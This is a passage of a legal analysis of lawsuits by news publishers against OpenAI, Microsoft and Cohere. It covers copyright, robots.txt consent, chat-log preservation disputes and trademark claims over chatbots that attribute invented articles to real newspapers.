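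The other allegations concern the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting them and then replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, over a million of them because the originals were gone. OpenAI proposed searching the sample for relevant conversations instead of handing it all over, but in January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's order to produce the full sample (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI's first version had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable".

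OpenAI denies misconduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were invading users' privacy, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). In August its lawyers called the motion an "end run around proving their case", MLex reported in *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

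The alleged misconduct could be serious without changing the rate for memorised text much. If a tenth of the sample is missing, verbatim copying would have to be about ninety times as common in the missing part to raise the overall rate tenfold. Judging by the 108 million total, the publishers' experts also seem to have searched the older conversations without finding much more. The alleged misconduct could matter more for retrieval, because the News Plaintiffs say that the replacements left conversations with retrieval under-represented, and the 20 million sample is their main evidence on retrieval.

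They want Stein to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying. That finding would bind a jury, but it would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct in the lawsuit, so citing it later as a measurement of what ChatGPT does would be a mistake.

### Fetched pages and robots.txt

ChatGPT's retrieval tool, Browse, uses Microsoft's Bing to search the web, and Bing returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then requests only the pages that look useful and answers from excerpts of them. OpenAI says that the system limits how many words an answer can take from one source, and that more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers complain about were only Bing's snippets.

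OpenAI argues first that this is fair use, because Browse extracts facts. If that fails, it argues that the publishers gave permission by not objecting. A website can use a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors to stay away. OpenAI announced its browsing program in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper did not block the program for almost a year. OpenAI says it could reasonably infer consent until then, as courts have allowed search engines to do.

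In their opposition of October 23, 2026, the publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The comparison with search engines is also doubtful, because publishers tolerated search crawlers largely for the readers they sent back. In June 2025, Google took 18 pages for each visitor it sent to a website and OpenAI took 1,500, according to figures from Cloudflare's chief executive that the publishers cite.

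Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the argument covers only copies it made before each publisher blocked it. The argument would help Cohere little, because the publishers suing it allege that they used robots.txt to tell its crawlers to stay away, and that it kept copying even after they sent a letter demanding that it stop.

### Training and output as separate questions

The federal government supports OpenAI on training. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1, that copying articles to train a model is fair use because training reveals nothing to the public and serves a different purpose from the articles. It also cites America's interest in leading the world in AI. But it treats the output as a separate use that courts should judge case by case, and accepts that an answer which reconstructs an article may not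 be transformative. It adds that a "tiny sliver" of such answers would not justify restricting training.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, draws the line in a similar place. It told the court that training is likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On either view, the Alliance's members could still win on the New Yorker article even if the Alliance lost the argument it has made since 2023, that training requires a licence.

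The publishers reject the division, arguing in their October opposition that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers, and that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove the absence of market harm. OpenAI offers a study by the economist Avi Goldfarb, who found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites less. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised the study but did no data analysis of their own. The publishers point to Microsoft's own records, which show that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to their sites less often than users of ordinary Bing search, although the public version of their brief omits the figures.

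Stein had not ruled on the summary judgment motions by early November 2026. A ruling for the publishers might not settle whether ChatGPT's answers infringe, because their motion seeks judgment on the retrieval and output claims only against Microsoft. PPC Land reported that the publishers are holding back the same claims against OpenAI until the court decides whether to impose sanctions over the logs.

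## Trademark law as an answer to false attribution

Copyright does not cover the invented Guardian article about Nova Scotia, because there was no original for the model to copy. The model may have imitated the Guardian's style, but copyright does not protect style. The publishers suing OpenAI also brought a state-law claim for misappropriation of their news. In *Opinion* (2025), Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed that claim because federal copyright law overrides such claims.

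Trademark law protects the name on a product, whatever the product contains. A company that sells its own handbags as Chanel bags infringes even if it never copied a Chanel design. The publishers suing Cohere argue that an AI company does the same when it puts a newspaper's name on its own text. In Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), they call this ordinary passing off. In one example, Cohere's Command model wrote "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and followed it with a made-up article.

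### The claim against Cohere

For both of their trademark counts, the publishers have to prove that they own valid marks, that Cohere used them in commerce without consent, and that this use is likely to confuse consumers about who made or sponsored the text. Cohere accepts that the marks are valid but disputed the rest in its motion to dismiss, which Judge McMahon denied on November 13, 2025.

On use in commerce, Cohere argued that a newspaper's name in an answer isn't attached to anything it sells, because customers pay for access to a model and not for any particular answer. It also argued that each answer goes to a single user. McMahon asked whether consumers saw the marks in connection with a commercial transaction, and found it plausible that they did, because Cohere offers its free online chat to attract paying customers. Cohere had cited a case about pop-up advertisements that appeared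 when people visited a competitor's website. The advertiser won because its pop-ups never displayed the competitor's mark, whereas Command's answers allegedly display the publishers' marks.

This reasoning fits the free trial better than it fits Cohere's main business. A bank that runs Command on its own computers has already bought it, and Cohere is not advertising to the employee who asks for an article. The publishers' broader argument, that answering questions for paying customers is itself a service, would cover the bank. McMahon relied mainly on the free trial and left the extent of Cohere's use for later. She also accepted that the use could divert readers and subscribers from the publishers, but she relied partly on the allegation that Command delivers copies of paywalled articles, which is a different problem from inventing articles.

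Cohere objected that the complaint did not identify anyone whom Command had actually confused. It added that the publishers had not addressed the eight factors that federal courts in New York usually weigh, such as the strength of the mark, the defendant's good faith and the sophistication of the buyers. McMahon replied that those factors are mainly for comparing similar marks, and Cohere did not deny that the marks in this case were identical. The publishers also did not need evidence of actual confusion before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

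McMahon thought confusion especially likely because publishers have announced licences with other AI companies. Each licence a publisher signs makes it easier to believe that an unlicensed chatbot also has permission, which strengthens the publisher's case against companies that haven't paid.

Cohere's next defence was nominative fair use, the rule that lets a shop advertise a Chanel bag as a Chanel bag. Cohere said it repeated a newspaper's name only to identify what the user had asked for, and that a mistake "has no bearing on the nature of the use". The publishers answered that by this logic any company could put Chanel's name on bags Chanel did not make, and McMahon agreed with them. Their comparison came from a real dispute, in which a court accepted a reseller's use of the name for genuine Chanel bags but not for counterfeits.

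The comparison isn't exact, because a counterfeiter chooses the mark to sell the bag, whereas a user of Command brings up the newspaper. A closer parallel would be a customer who asks for a Chanel bag and receives a homemade one from a shop assistant who thinks it is Chanel. The customer is still misled, so the publishers' argument still holds. McMahon said she was "doubtful" that the defence applies here, but she did not rule on it.

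Finally, Cohere argued that trademark law should not govern "communicative products", and cited Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003). The company Dastar had edited an old television series, whose copyright had lapsed, and sold it as its own. Fox sued for reverse passing off, which means presenting somebody else's work as one's own, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim. McMahon held that the Dastar ruling does not protect a company that presents its own work as somebody else's. The publishers also rely on Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products (2023), a case about a dog toy that resembled a whiskey bottle. The Supreme Court held that a product's expressive content does not excuse using another company's mark to indicate who made the product.

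McMahon had to take the alleged facts as true at that stage, and she decided only that they would support the claims if the publishers proved them. She did not find that Cohere broke the law. Thompson Coburn suggested that the decision may be the first to hold that misattributed hallucinations can create liability under the Lanham Act. Danielle Coffey celebrated the ruling in the News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, but called it only a first step.

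### Where the Cohere case stands

Cohere has since answered the complaint, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who also handles discovery in the OpenAI cases, has taken over discovery in this one, according to *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their newsroom AI policies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Cohere could use these policies to question the publishers' claim that their names stand for carefully checked journalism, particularly if some newsrooms let AI write drafts.

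Requests for summary judgment and the two sides' joint trial plan are due on December 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). By then the publishers will need stronger evidence than their investigators' examples, because a court deciding summary judgment looks at the evidence and no longer assumes that the complaint's allegations are true. Records of what Cohere's actual users asked for and received would be the most useful.

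### Which errors trademark law reaches

The theory fits invented articles best, because the AI company's system produced the whole text, the newspaper's name is on it, and there is no real article for the name to identify.

Distorted articles are a harder case for trademark law. When Apple's news summaries falsely reported under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione had shot himself, the false sentence was Apple's own and real people received it, both of which would have given the BBC a better case than the publishers have against Cohere. But the summary was based on a real BBC story, so Apple could have argued that it used the name to identify that story. In Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies (1976), the comedy group Monty Python stopped ABC from broadcasting programmes that the network had cut by about a quarter, partly because the cut versions misrepresented the group's work under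 its own name. It is unclear how much of that decision still applies after Dastar.

Encyclopaedia Britannica sued the AI search company Perplexity in September 2025 and later OpenAI, combining copyright and trademark claims in both cases. Like the publishers suing Cohere, it objects to invented text under its name. It also objects to reproductions of its entries that leave parts out without telling the reader. An omission can mislead, for instance if an entry on a medicine loses its warning. But every summary omits something, so a court would have to separate misleading omissions from harmless ones. If the court were too strict, the safest course for developers would be to stop naming their sources, which would leave readers and publishers worse off.

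A false attribution can give two publishers a possible claim. When ChatGPT attributed a Washington Post passage to the New York Times, the Post lost credit for its work. The Post has the better grievance but the weaker claim, because its loss resembles reverse passing off and Dastar is an obstacle to such claims. The Times could try a claim for ordinary passing off, since ChatGPT presented somebody else's text as the Times's, but it would struggle to show much harm because the passage was genuine journalism from a respectable newspaper.

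Trademark law hardly applies to dead or made-up links, because a link that leads to an error page shows the reader no text under the newspaper's name. Such a link might still help prove confusion if it appeared below an invented article and made the article look sourced.

### Dilution, and why the publishers dropped it

The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution, even if nobody is confused. The owner must show that someone else's commercial use is likely to make the mark less distinctive (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment). A dilution claim seems well suited to the Alliance's complaint about brands, because a reader who knows that ChatGPT wrote a bad paragraph may still think less of the newspaper named in it.

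The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Mercury News and the Denver Post brought this claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the companies had used their names on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing". In April 2025 Stein let the claim proceed. OpenAI had disputed only whether the marks were famous, meaning widely recognised by the general public across the United States, so Stein did not have to decide whether a hallucination tarnishes a newspaper's name. He found it plausible that the marks were famous because the papers had been in print for more than a century, circulated in all 50 states and had won 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them.

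Dilution claims require a famous mark, which excludes most publications. In December 2025 Stein allowed Ziff Davis to pursue dilution of Mashable but not of CNET, PCMag or IGN, because the company had not adequately alleged that those names were famous, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. If CNET has trouble meeting this requirement, a small-town weekly has almost no chance, however badly a chatbot misuses its name. The claims against Cohere do not require fame.

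The dilution claims never reached a trial. In June 2026 The New York Times offered to drop its claims in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). The Daily News (2026) plaintiffs did the same, and both cited "judicial economy." In August Stein permanently dismissed these claims, along with most of Ziff Davis's. Ziff Davis may still bring claims about some newer models, including GPT-5, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

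No court found anything wrong with the claims, and the publishers had good reasons to simplify their case. The usual remedy for dilution is an injunction, and money is available only if the defendant acted wilfully, so dilution would have added little to a dispute over millions of copyrighted articles. But discovery had already taken place, and if it had produced strong evidence that ChatGPT was damaging the newspapers' names, the publishers would probably have been more reluctant to give up the claims for good.

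The Times is still pursuing trademark claims. In May 2026 it and the Chicago Tribune were defending their copyright and trademark claims against Perplexity, which had asked a judge to narrow them, Law360 reported.

### Who is answerable, and to whom

Trademark law greatly helps publishers because they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Cohere presumably doesn't want Command to make up articles, and its lawyers called the inventions "nothing more than an error". But a company that confuses consumers by mistake still infringes. Its good faith is one factor in deciding whether confusion is likely, and it may reduce what the company has to pay.

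A developer can also argue that the user who typed the request is responsible. Perplexity has tried to blame its users for infringing answers, and the Times and the Tribune reply that Perplexity built the system that produces those answers. The High Court in London rejected a similar argument in Getty Images v Stability AI (2025). Early versions of Stability's image generator sometimes produced pictures with garbled copies of Getty's watermarks. The judge held that Stability, not the user who wrote the prompt, was responsible for the marks.

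Unlike McMahon, the judge in London had heard the evidence at a trial. Getty proved infringement only for a few watermarks from old versions of the model, and the judge stressed how limited this finding was. Getty also claimed that the watermarks harmed the reputation of its marks, but that claim failed for lack of evidence. American publishers could easily get the same result, proving that a model misused their names but not that it did so often or that it harmed them.

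Trademark law offers the misinformed reader much less. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2014), the Supreme Court said that a deceived consumer cannot sue under the Lanham Act, which protects commercial interests. Someone who relied on the invented Guardian article would depend on the Guardian to sue, and any damages would go to the newspaper.

Trademark infringement also depends little on whether the text is true. An invented Guardian article could infringe even if every fact in it were correct, and Cohere could comply with the law while Command still told the false Nova Scotia story, as long as it didn't name the Guardian. Leaving out the name would help readers somewhat by removing a false reason to believe the story, but the story would still wrongly present Tom Bagley, who died in the attack, as alive.

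### Disclaimers, refusals and verified links

The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would probably not satisfy the publishers. It warns readers that some of the text may be wrong, but not that the Guardian never published any of it. The federal appeals court for New York has also put a heavy burden on companies that rely on disclaimers, requiring evidence that the disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion (Home Box Office v. Showtime, 1987). A warning directly above the text that the model does not have the article and has made one up would work better, but it would also make the answer useless, so the model might as well refuse.

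Disclaimers have worked better against defamation claims. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and partly on the fact that the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. People misquoted in an invented article may therefore find it harder to hold a developer responsible than the newspaper does.

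Refusing to supply articles the model cannot access would fully resolve the trademark complaint. In their brief, the publishers accept that Command could lawfully reply that it "does not have access to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram article you requested", because this uses the newspaper's name only to identify its article. Training alone does not make a model refuse reliably, so a developer could add separate software that detects requests naming an outlet and a headline, and blocks the answer if the system has not retrieved a matching page. This would also block some harmless requests, such as one for a parody of a Guardian article, but that seems a minor drawback.

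Verified links would go further. The system would credit an outlet only for text it had found on the outlet's own site, and would check that the link worked before showing it. This should prevent most invented articles, wrong credits and dead links. It would not prevent distortion, because a model can misreport a page it has correctly identified. Verification also requires the developer to have access to the page, which the publishers suing Cohere want the court to restrict. The publishers could resolve this by offering an index of headlines, authors and web addresses that AI companies could check without copying the articles, which would give away very little of what publishers sell.

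### Proving the damage

The publishers could win an injunction without proving that their reputations suffered. Since 2020 the Lanham Act has presumed that a trademark owner who proves infringement will suffer irreparable harm, although the defendant can rebut this. The Act also provides statutory damages for the use of counterfeit marks, and the publishers already describe the marks on Command's invented articles as counterfeit.

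Compensation for a damaged reputation would be much harder to get. Courts in New York generally award damages for actual losses only if consumers were in fact confused or the defendant intended to deceive them, so intent can matter at this stage. The publishers allege that Cohere has reduced their income from subscriptions, advertising and online sales. But newspapers' income has fallen for many reasons, and the publishers would have to show how much of the loss false articles caused.

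Publishers could start with records of how many real users received invented articles under a publisher's name. An experiment could then measure the effect on trust by having some participants read an invented article under the Guardian's name and others read the same text without it. The researchers would tell everyone that the article was false and ask how much they trusted the Guardian. If the first group trusted it less, the publishers would still need to estimate how many subscriptions they had lost as a result.

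Even in a good experiment, every participant would learn that the article is false, whereas many real readers never find out. A publisher could therefore have excellent evidence of confusion but hardly any evidence of damage to its reputation. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose employees may seldom ask it for newspaper articles, so the loss in this case may be too small to measure.
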